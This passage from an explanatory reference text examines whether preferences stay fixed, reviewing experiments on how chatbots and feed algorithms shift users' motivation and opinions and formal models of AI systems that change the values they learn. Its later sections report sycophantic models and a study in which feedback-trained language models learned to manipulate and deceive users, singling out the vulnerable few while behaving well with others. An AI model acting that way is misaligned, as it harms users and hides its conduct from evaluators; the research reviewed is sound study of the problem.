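This is a serious objection to judging a policy by how satisfied people are afterwards, but it is hard to apply. People seldom know exactly how they came by their tastes, and most acquire many of them in childhood without choosing them. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, can help in some cases. If a smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes, the government has a reason to discourage her habit that doesn't depend on its own opinion of smoking. But upbringing and policy can shape meta-preferences too.

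The economist Robert Sugden avoids the question by asking what opportunities people have. He argues that a person can value being free to act on whatever preferences she turns out to have, even if they change or are inconsistent. This view would favour keeping the road out of the village open, whichever life she ends up liking. It gives less guidance when a policy must replace some opportunities with others, or when the options themselves change people's tastes.

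A cautious government could choose to act only when people's old and new tastes agree. The after-school fine in Asnières would meet this standard if parents approved of it both before and after living with it. The standard doesn't resolve the case of the woman and the village, because her two worldviews disagree.

### How far a parameter can be treated as fixed

The Dutch evidence supports treating an adult's attitude to financial risk as fixed for a few years of ordinary life. A bank forecasting how its customers will respond to a slightly higher interest rate next year can largely ignore changes in their tastes, provided it has measured their attitudes well and in a similar setting. It is more likely to be wrong if it uses their lottery choices to predict their health decisions.

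Repeated surveys mostly track people whose surroundings stay much the same. The Dutch households in Salamanca's data grew older, changed jobs and had children, but their schools were not redesigned and they did not face new fines for lateness. The year-to-year correlation of 0.97 therefore does not show how they would respond to such changes. In Delhi, by contrast, having poor classmates made wealthy pupils more generous.

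A motive's stability over time also doesn't show that it will survive an incentive. A motive can last for ten years without an incentive and weaken on the day someone introduces one, as the laboratory experiments with fines suggest. An estimate of public spirit from a town without a fine may predict behaviour well in another town without a fine, but badly in the same town after it adopts one. Researchers who call such a parameter stable should therefore say which policies they have tested it under. To extend that range, they have to measure the motive under another policy, not just at a later date under the same one.

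## Experiments on how AI systems change what users want

Salamanca's Dutch data come from the years before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether tastes stay as steady in people who use a chatbot every day. Researchers have since run experiments in which they randomly choose who uses an AI system. Most of these systems are language models, which generate text in reply to a user's request. A few are the ranking algorithms that determine what people see on social media.

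After an hour with a chatbot, a person may make a different choice, state a different opinion, hold a new factual belief or feel less interested in their work, even if their preferences haven't changed. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from passing wants and practical goals to identity and abstract values, such as security or benevolence. The experiments mostly measure wants, goals and opinions, and few follow people for long after they stop using the system.

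### Interest in working alone

In the Fortune article *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, Braun (2025) reports that Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three colleagues gave about 3,500 people office tasks such as drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both without help. Those who switched from ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11 per cent drop in intrinsic motivation and a 20 per cent rise in boredom. Wu's team think people felt less in charge of the work they did with ChatGPT, and so less attached to it.

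Wu's team asked people how they felt, whereas Deci timed what students chose to do. A drop of 11 per cent from a rating of 5 on a seven-point scale would be about half a point.

The second task may also have seemed dull only by contrast with the first. Someone who has just had an email written for her in seconds may find writing the next one tedious, even if she likes writing emails as much as before. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment on about 270 professionals, who wrote by hand, worked on their ideas with an AI system, or copied and pasted its text. After the first task, those who had copied reported up to 29 per cent more enjoyment and satisfaction than those who had written by hand. When everyone then wrote by hand, those who had copied were 21 per cent less satisfied with the result than those who had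 written by hand throughout. These findings partly support the contrast explanation, since a contrast effect would produce both differences.

Contrast doesn't explain everything, because people who had copied also felt nearly 10 per cent less capable and found the work less meaningful. Both differences remained after the second task. People who had worked on their own ideas with the AI system gave answers much like those of people who had worked without it. Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, thinks the effects of copying could make people enjoy their jobs less in the long term. But the experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, and feeling less capable is a belief about oneself rather than a preference.

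### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured whether people chose to skip problems after losing AI help. They gave Americans a series of problems and let some participants get the answers from GPT-5, a language model, in a sidebar. They then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

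| Task | Participants analysed | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment may overstate the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass this test by asking GPT-5, and so stay in the experiment. The other two experiments tested everyone's skills beforehand. An average of those two calculated for this reference, with more weight on the larger, gives a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.31. The effect is therefore small but probably real.

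Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that does not depend on ability, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But a serious attempt at a fraction problem takes more effort for someone who is out of practice, and the AI group had practised less and solved fewer of the final problems. They may have been just as willing to work as the others, but skipped more problems because they found them harder.

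The researchers' own two explanations don't require a change in taste either. Quick answers may change people's idea of how long a problem should take, or people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do. In the repeated fractions experiment, people who had mostly asked for answers skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5 per cent. The groups had skipped about equally often before using the AI, but people chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately afterwards and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

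### Goals written by a machine

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) report a two-week experiment for which they preregistered their predictions and methods. They asked 470 American adults to write about the past year. Some participants then wrote three goals for themselves, while others retyped three goals that a language model had drafted from what they had written.

The goals the model wrote were more specific and easier to measure, but people felt less committed to them, rating their commitment at 4.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.1 for goals they had written themselves. Among the 332 who returned two weeks later, 73 per cent of those with their own goals said they had acted on at least two, compared with 47 per cent of those with goals the model wrote.

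This large difference may not reflect a change in what anyone wanted. The researchers had asked about important moments of the past year, not plans, so the model had to guess what each person would like to do next. People were also less likely to agree that the goals it gave them reflected what they truly wanted, so someone who ignored a goal to run three times a week, for example, may never have wanted to run.

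Chi and colleagues think the goals failed because people did not feel the goals were their own. In their statistical analysis, differences in this sense of ownership accounted for most or all of the difference in commitment, while differences in the quality of the goals did not. But someone who receives the wrong goal will also feel that it isn't hers. If the model had only reworded goals people had already written, any loss of commitment would be better evidence that the model's involvement weakened their motivation.

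### When AI help leaves motivation unchanged or raises it

People may also respond to just knowing that a machine can do the work. In a preregistered experiment, *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge three slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some were told that a human professional had written them and others that an AI system had. The AI label made the task seem only slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. It also made people 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, a fall of 13 per cent relative to the average.

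Participants might have thought that the campaign no longer needed their help. But they also rated the slogans as worse when they believed an AI system had written them, which would have been a reason to offer a better one. Most of the fall came from the Dutch participants. Nikolova and colleagues mention another experiment, by Abel and Johnson, in which an AI label increased people's effort on a later reading task.

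Some studies find that using AI makes people more interested. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in a supervised room. Those with access to AI enjoyed learning more and did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking for information. The advantage lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

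The gains can also be temporary. *When does ChatGPT help or hinder?*, a review of research on students learning English, includes a study of 69 learners whose motivation rose after they used ChatGPT but had declined by a later test. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT increased job satisfaction, but the increase disappeared after two weeks.

*Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?* describes an experiment in which people who wrote advertising copy with AI felt less strongly that they had earned their pay. The researchers detected no change in how participants spent the money, but the amount was too small for this to be a strong test.

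### Writing assistants with opinions

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favoured one side. These participants argued for that side more often, and their own opinions were closer to it in a survey afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most did not notice the bias, and that the researchers found a similar effect with a second topic.

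Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues confirmed the effect in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty, standardized tests and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The AI's suggestions changed opinions more than reading similar arguments did, and warning people about the bias did not remove the effect.

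New arguments therefore cannot fully explain the change. Interviews and observations in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest another reason. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they spent their time considering ideas the assistant offered. Someone who sees good arguments on both sides of the death penalty may lean towards whichever side she has just been writing about. Her opinion would then be partly a product of the task, like the prices people put on bets, and her deeper values could be unchanged.

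A biased source can also change people's opinions when they write nothing themselves. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results, some with an AI summary that took a position. The summaries moved readers' opinions, intentions and policy support towards that position. Some summaries emphasised harms to health, and a person who learns of such a harm may support new rules without valuing health any more than before.

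These experiments measured opinions soon after people saw the AI text. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had a language model argue against a conspiracy theory in conversation with people who believed it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A short conversation can therefore have a lasting effect, though here it was on a belief about facts rather than a preference.

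### Flattering advice

Language models are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with users or praise them more than the facts justify. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people who ask for advice about a quarrel. They ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, and in one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Participants who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

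Willingness to apologise is closer to a social preference than an opinion about standardized tests. But someone who thinks she did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise, however much she cares about her friend. The experiments measured what people intended to do just after the advice, and many may have reconciled with the other person anyway. If the experimenters had then told participants how several neutral people judged the same quarrel and asked again whether they would apologise, the answers would have shown whether the advice had changed only their view of who was to blame.

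### A month with a chatbot

People can crave something they don't much enjoy, as some smokers do with cigarettes. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, looked for a similar pattern in people who talk to chatbots. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user, and randomly assigned people to different versions. In trials that had 3,532 participants and lasted up to a month, people showed signs of still wanting the relationship-seeking versions even after coming to enjoy them less. A month of regular use did not detectably improve their psychological or social wellbeing.

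This experiment comes closer than most of the others to measuring a newly formed want, because people developed it through repeated experience. As with the taste for pasta acquired in Italy, the test is whether people still want to talk to the chatbot after some weeks without it. They might also want to talk to it because they now believe it understands them. Correcting that belief could remove the attachment without changing how much they value being understood.

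Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they spent less time with others. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the correlation does not show that longer use made people lonely.

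### Changing what people see on social media

Theorists have long suspected that feed-ranking algorithms change what people like. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) presents a model in which an algorithm that mostly recommends what already seems popular with its users can make their tastes diverge. But the model assumes that people come to prefer what an algorithm recommends, which only experiments can test.

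The largest experiments found little change in opinions. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, replaced users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with posts in chronological order for three months around the 2020 American election. Users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political opinions and their dislike of the other party did not change significantly. Other researchers later noted that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm during part of this period, so the comparison was not with its ordinary feed.

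In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or one-sided recommendations on an imitation of YouTube. They also found little effect on opinions, though participants used the site only briefly.

For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American campaign. Seeing fewer such posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. These are small changes in feeling, and they may last only as long as the feeds stay altered.

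*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to the algorithm's feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on made some political opinions more conservative, including views on the war in Ukraine, but turning it off did not move them back. The algorithm did not change which party users said they supported.

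This result passes the usual withdrawal test for a lasting change in preference, but it doesn't show that users' political values changed. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so their feeds still contained those activists' posts. As in Gächter's experiments with employers and workers, the original influence was gone but had left people in different circumstances. To test whether values had changed, researchers would also have had to restore the list of accounts each person followed before the experiment.

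### Whether any change counts as a durable preference

None of these experiments clearly shows a durable change in preference. The experiments on office tasks and fractions removed the AI system but measured its effects within minutes. The people who received goals from a model were still less committed two weeks later, but they may never have wanted those goals. The conspiracy theorists changed their minds for at least two months, but this was a change in belief rather than preference. The X users' opinions did not return to where they had been, but their feeds also stayed different, which may have sustained the new opinions.

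None of these studies tested whether accurate information would undo an effect on motivation. In some cases this would be easy to test. Researchers could tell people who had used GPT-5 how long a fraction problem normally takes, or show them that they can solve one. If those people then skipped no more problems than anyone else, their earlier reluctance would have come from a mistaken belief about the work or about their own ability.

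The lack of evidence for lasting change is weak reassurance, because many participants already use AI and the experiments add little to that use. Nikolova and colleagues cite surveys from early 2026 in which 43 per cent of American workers and 32 per cent of European workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. The control group may include someone who has written her emails with ChatGPT for two years, and fifteen minutes without it will not make her like someone who has never used it. If years of use have already changed what people want from their work, both groups will have changed, and comparing them will not reveal the change.

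## Learning a person's values while changing them

In the experiments on chatbots and feeds, researchers decided what each participant saw and then measured what had changed. A value learner acts and measures at the same time, so it may change the preferences it is estimating.

### From choices to values

AI researchers call the inference of wants from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. In a common version, every option has a reward, which is a number for how much the person values it. She usually picks options with higher rewards, but not always. The probability that she picks option a is proportional to

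exp(βR(a)),

where R(a) is the option's reward and β measures how reliably she picks what she values most.

In an invented example, an app offers a woman a volunteer shift at a food bank every Saturday. Its designers set β to 1, which fixes the unit of reward. Over several months, the app records that she takes the shift 73 per cent of the time and otherwise stays at home. The app then estimates the rewards that make this record most likely. Only the difference in reward between the two options matters, and it comes to ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The app uses this estimate to decide what to offer her next.

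This procedure assumes fixed tastes twice. It pools all the Saturdays, which assumes that the same rewards lay behind every choice. It then uses the estimate to plan the app's own actions, which assumes that those actions won't change the rewards.

### A person who is still finding out what she likes

People often don't know what they will enjoy until they try it. A film viewer, for example, might try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches such a person make repeated choices. The person finds out how rewarding each choice was and gradually chooses better, but the observer sees only the choices.

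How much the observer can learn depends on how her choices improve. If we know only that her average loss from choosing worse options shrinks towards zero, the observer can find her favourite almost as well as she does by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. But he may never learn how much she values anything else. If she always watches thrillers, she may dislike every other genre or like them all equally, and her choices would be the same either way.

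The observer can learn more if the viewer keeps sampling other genres according to the formula above, using her current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth. If β is 1 and she settles into watching thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and westerns 10 per cent, thrillers are worth ln 2 (about 0.69) more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3 (about 1.10) more than westerns. Her early mistakes distort the percentages, but less so as the record grows. If her estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes about four times as many choices.

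These theorems are about idealized people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the more favourable result fits real people poorly, because a person would need exact estimates of her rewards to follow the formula perfectly.

Even so, their problem is easier than learning tastes that change, because the viewer's rewards stay fixed. Her early choices are poor evidence about those rewards, but they are still evidence. If her taste really moved from thrillers to documentaries, averaging all her choices would suggest that she likes both, though she may never have liked both at once. The observer could ignore old choices, but he would then have fewer to learn from. He also only watches her choose, whereas a recommender selects which films to show her, so her record partly reflects the recommender's earlier decisions.

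### Misreading a motive the system has suppressed

Now suppose the food bank app starts offering points for each shift, worth 0.5 to the woman. Under separability, the shift would be worth 1.5 more than staying at home, and she would take it 82 per cent of the time. Instead, the points make volunteering feel like a job and remove her social motive while the app offers them. The shift is then worth only 0.5 more than staying at home, and she takes it 62 per cent of the time.

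An app that assumes separability subtracts the 0.5 for the points and estimates that she places no value on the food bank, when the points themselves produced this result. Nothing she does while the points are on offer will correct the error. If the app doubles the points, her rate of volunteering returns to 73 per cent, the same as before the app offered any, and the app records a success.

More data of the same kind would only increase the app's statistical confidence in its estimates. Its designers could add crowding parameters to the model, but to estimate them they would have to vary the number of points and sometimes offer none.

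### Making people easier to satisfy

The app went wrong because its estimate was wrong, but a system can also do harm when its estimates are accurate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for fast food. Its developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. Encouraging Alice to eat well keeps causing friction, while easing her worries about her health leaves her content with fast food. The assistant therefore eases her worries, and she ends up genuinely satisfied.

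Even when a system measures a person's satisfaction correctly, it can raise that satisfaction either by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants to something easier to supply. A training method that counts only satisfaction rewards both equally. It would give a high score to the fox in Elster's example, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach.

### A model in which rewards can change

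Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts over many steps. At each step, the system takes an action a in the current state s, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a known probability. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the move. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

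Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, θ. It has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of world states, Θ the set of the person's cognitive states, and A the set of the system's actions. T gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which assigns a reward to any move, including those made while the person is in a different cognitive state.

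A cognitive state includes anything that affects how someone evaluates the system's actions, so beliefs and moods count as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues would rather separate these, and think it strange to call a change of belief a change of reward, but they note that existing reward-learning techniques capture them all together. The model therefore describes changes that a value learner would detect, which may not be changes in preference as economists define it.

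A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected total of R_θ. If no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach, the DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide how much each version of the person counts by choosing a function U(ξ) that scores a whole history ξ of world states, cognitive states and actions. Choosing U is the hard part, because once it is fixed, the designer can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process.

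Carroll and colleagues say that a system's policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she passes through, compared with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy influences her. Both definitions include changes that are only side effects.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one state of the world and two cognitive states. At each step, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

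| | Score for showing conspiracy theories | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximizes reward as Bob feels it at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob is still his natural self when he sees it. By the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100. Over H steps, always influencing him gives a total reward of 100H − 200, while leaving him alone gives 10H. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps they are 100 and 30, and the system always influences him for this and any longer horizon.

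The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If natural Bob scored his first conspiracy theory at −1,000, influencing him would still yield more reward over 13 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two reward functions who cannot change back. If her long-run average reward would be higher after the influence than under any policy that avoids it, then maximizing reward as felt at the time means influencing her once the horizon is long enough.

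One could object that natural Bob should score the loss of his old self in proportion to how long it will last, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers dispute.

A simple alternative is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone, as most people would want. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

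A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also end up changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he becomes miserable.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices of U. The table shows what each recommends if Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out wanting to be a poet.

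| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Do nothing | Encourage |
| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had without the system | Do nothing | Encourage |
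| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with influence forbidden | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person he could become | Do nothing | Do nothing |

A system that maximizes real-time reward would spare Derek, because his unhappiness counts against it, but it would convert Bob. Recommenders trained to maximize long-term clicks optimize roughly this objective.

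Final reward gives a system even more freedom, since only the last version of the person judges what happened. It favours converting Bob even over a single step, because the converted Bob scores the conversion at 100 and natural Bob's −100 never counts. In Derek's case, the system encourages him until the last step and then stops, so he ends up ambitious again and looks back on his poetry with approval.

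Natural shifts reward avoids some of the lock-in of initial reward by letting evaluations develop as they would have without the system. But Derek would have remained ambitious if left alone, so the system still makes him a poet. The system also cannot aim to improve people's preferences beyond what they would have reached by themselves. Constrained real-time reward goes further by requiring the person's cognitive states to follow their natural course exactly, which leaves the system with nothing to do in most of the examples.

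Myopic reward keeps the system from planning to change users so that it can earn more reward later. The system would still encourage Derek, because he approves now, and it would keep showing Bob conspiracy theories if he already believed them.

Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right version of the person, but that choice is an ethical judgement. Acting on the chosen version's values can also change what the person values, as it would if the designer picked the ambitious Derek.

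ParetoUD is meant to avoid that judgement. It accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. This allows influence that every version welcomes. For Bob, however, each conspiracy theory leaves his natural self 110 points worse off than inaction, so only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction passes by construction, so the rule would probably recommend it often in real settings.

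Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight formulas either permits unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. They also give a reason to doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. In their example, Diana is lying on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. No rule that uses only the scores and the probabilities of change can express the view that the trainer should nudge Diana but nobody should convert Bob.

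Invented examples like these can show that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail in a real product. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes them. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the designer still faces an ethical choice even with nothing left to estimate. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

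### What happens when developers train on user feedback

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished responses and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because the person judges a response after reading it. A response can then score higher because it flatters the person, sounds confident or omits awkward facts, even if it is no better. Training could therefore encourage sycophancy, which people rated more highly in Cheng's experiments on quarrels.

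Marcus Williams and colleagues tested the incentive directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, models learned to recognize and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, a pattern that an average over all users could easily hide. Further safety training, or using a second model to judge the responses, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

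Language models played the users in this experiment, so it shows what the training rewards, not how real people would respond. A case from ordinary use came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

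Neither case shows that anyone's preferences changed, since a model can get a better rating by flattering a user without changing what she wants. But training that rewards whatever raises the rating would also reward changing what she wants if that raised the rating further.

### Shorter and longer horizons

One remedy is to stop a system from planning far ahead. A recommender that looks one step ahead cannot learn a strategy that takes ten steps, and it has no time to recover an initial loss like the −100 from natural Bob. In that example, limiting the horizon to two steps is enough to protect him.

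But some kinds of influence increase a system's reward immediately. Clickbait attracts more clicks today but makes people trust the recommender less afterwards. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system with a horizon of one step shows clickbait to every user who still trusts it, while a system with a longer horizon accounts for the later loss and mostly avoids clickbait. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening or shortening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and encourage another. A very short horizon also makes the system less useful, just as a tutor who considered only the student's next answer would never set a hard exercise.

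### Penalizing departures from a natural course

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a recommender would change users' preferences before it is released. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a list of the same length, x. To calculate an item's value to the user, they multiply each number in u by the corresponding number in x and add the results. At each step, the recommender shows the user several items and she picks one.

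A neural network learns to estimate a user's preferences at the next step from the selections she was shown and the choices she made. To forecast her preferences under a recommender she has never used, the designers let that recommender make a selection, simulate her choice, feed it back into the network and repeat. Like the food bank app, the method assumes that the designers know how choices depend on preferences, but it doesn't require them to know how preferences change.

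To judge the forecast, the designers need to compare it with a course of change they trust. Carroll and colleagues suggest using the way her preferences would develop if she saw random selections, which they call natural preference shifts. For the items she picks, the penalty is the difference between their value to her under her new preferences and their value under her natural ones. If the new recommender leads her to watch a video that she values at 8, and she would naturally have valued it at 3, that video adds 5 to the penalty.

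They tested this on simulated users whose preferences changed according to Bernheim's theory of chosen preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove the users' preferences to a single point. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly, and under random selections they drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the myopic one. The myopic one did 40 per cent worse than a recommender trained with the penalty, which still attracted engagement.

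The simulation shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The last comparison partly follows from the design, since a recommender trained to do well on a measure should score well on it. The test used no real users' preferences. A random feed is also a questionable substitute for life without a recommender, because it shows people things they would never have looked for.

### Asking people how they want to change

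Some people use a recommender because they want it to change them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that a penalty for unnatural shifts in preferences treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A system that gradually taught him to enjoy them would help him, even though it would move his preferences far from their natural course.

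One proposal is for recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, including how they want their tastes to develop and which kinds of influence they accept. A recommender that could predict how a film would affect a viewer's tastes could ask for her consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about violence. It could also show her the tastes it has inferred, so that she could reject, for example, a taste for 1970s musicals inferred from a few evenings' viewing.

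Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests stated which of her future wishes should count. DR-MDPs cannot express such an instruction directly, because their reward functions score the system's actions and not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring those changes too, which would help in Alice's case.

The objection is that a system could change the meta-preferences first. If it persuaded Alice that caring about her diet was vain, it would then have her permission to order the burgers. Ashton and Franklin concede the point and say that nobody knows how easy this would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, but their paper is a proposal with no experiment, and the claim is about people whom no system has been trying to change.

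### Limits on the size and speed of change

Kanwal and Tran would let a system influence people within limits. They compare a person's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy, π, with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance and E an average over what might happen. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps may not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum δ. They intend the budget to limit the total change and δ to limit its speed.

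Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch to build on, and the formulas don't yet fully do what they intend. Each Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the baseline, not how far she has just moved, so a system could shift her by the full amount δ in one step. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap the change between steps. A single lasting change also counts against the budget at every later step. If a tutor gives a pupil a love of algebra that puts her permanently 0.1 from the baseline, a budget of 5 runs out after 50 steps, although the tutor changed her only once. And because the formula compares averages, a policy that is equally likely to push someone strongly to the left or strongly to the right could show no divergence at all.

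Designers could repair all of this, but they would still have to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a good human tutor in education. They admit that a baseline of no intervention suits someone at risk of manipulation but not someone whose preferences are already leading her into addiction or violence, because staying close to it would harm her. Setting B and δ also takes ethical judgement, and nobody has yet tested such limits on users.

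### What experiments on incentives add

Economists who study crowding-out have already had to measure motives that their own interventions change, and some of their methods would also work for value learners.

The simplest method is to withdraw the intervention. If the food bank app stopped offering points for two months and the woman went back to taking 73 per cent of the shifts, that would show that the points had only suppressed her motive. If she took half of them, that would show that the effect lasted, though not why. A better method is to introduce points for only some volunteers, chosen at random, because ending an incentive doesn't always restore what came before it, as the Haifa day-care centres found with their fine. Researchers have used both methods on people, with bonuses, matched donations and social media feeds. It is still only a proposal that a value learner should use them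 routinely to check its own estimates. The drawback is that users get worse service while a useful feature is withdrawn.

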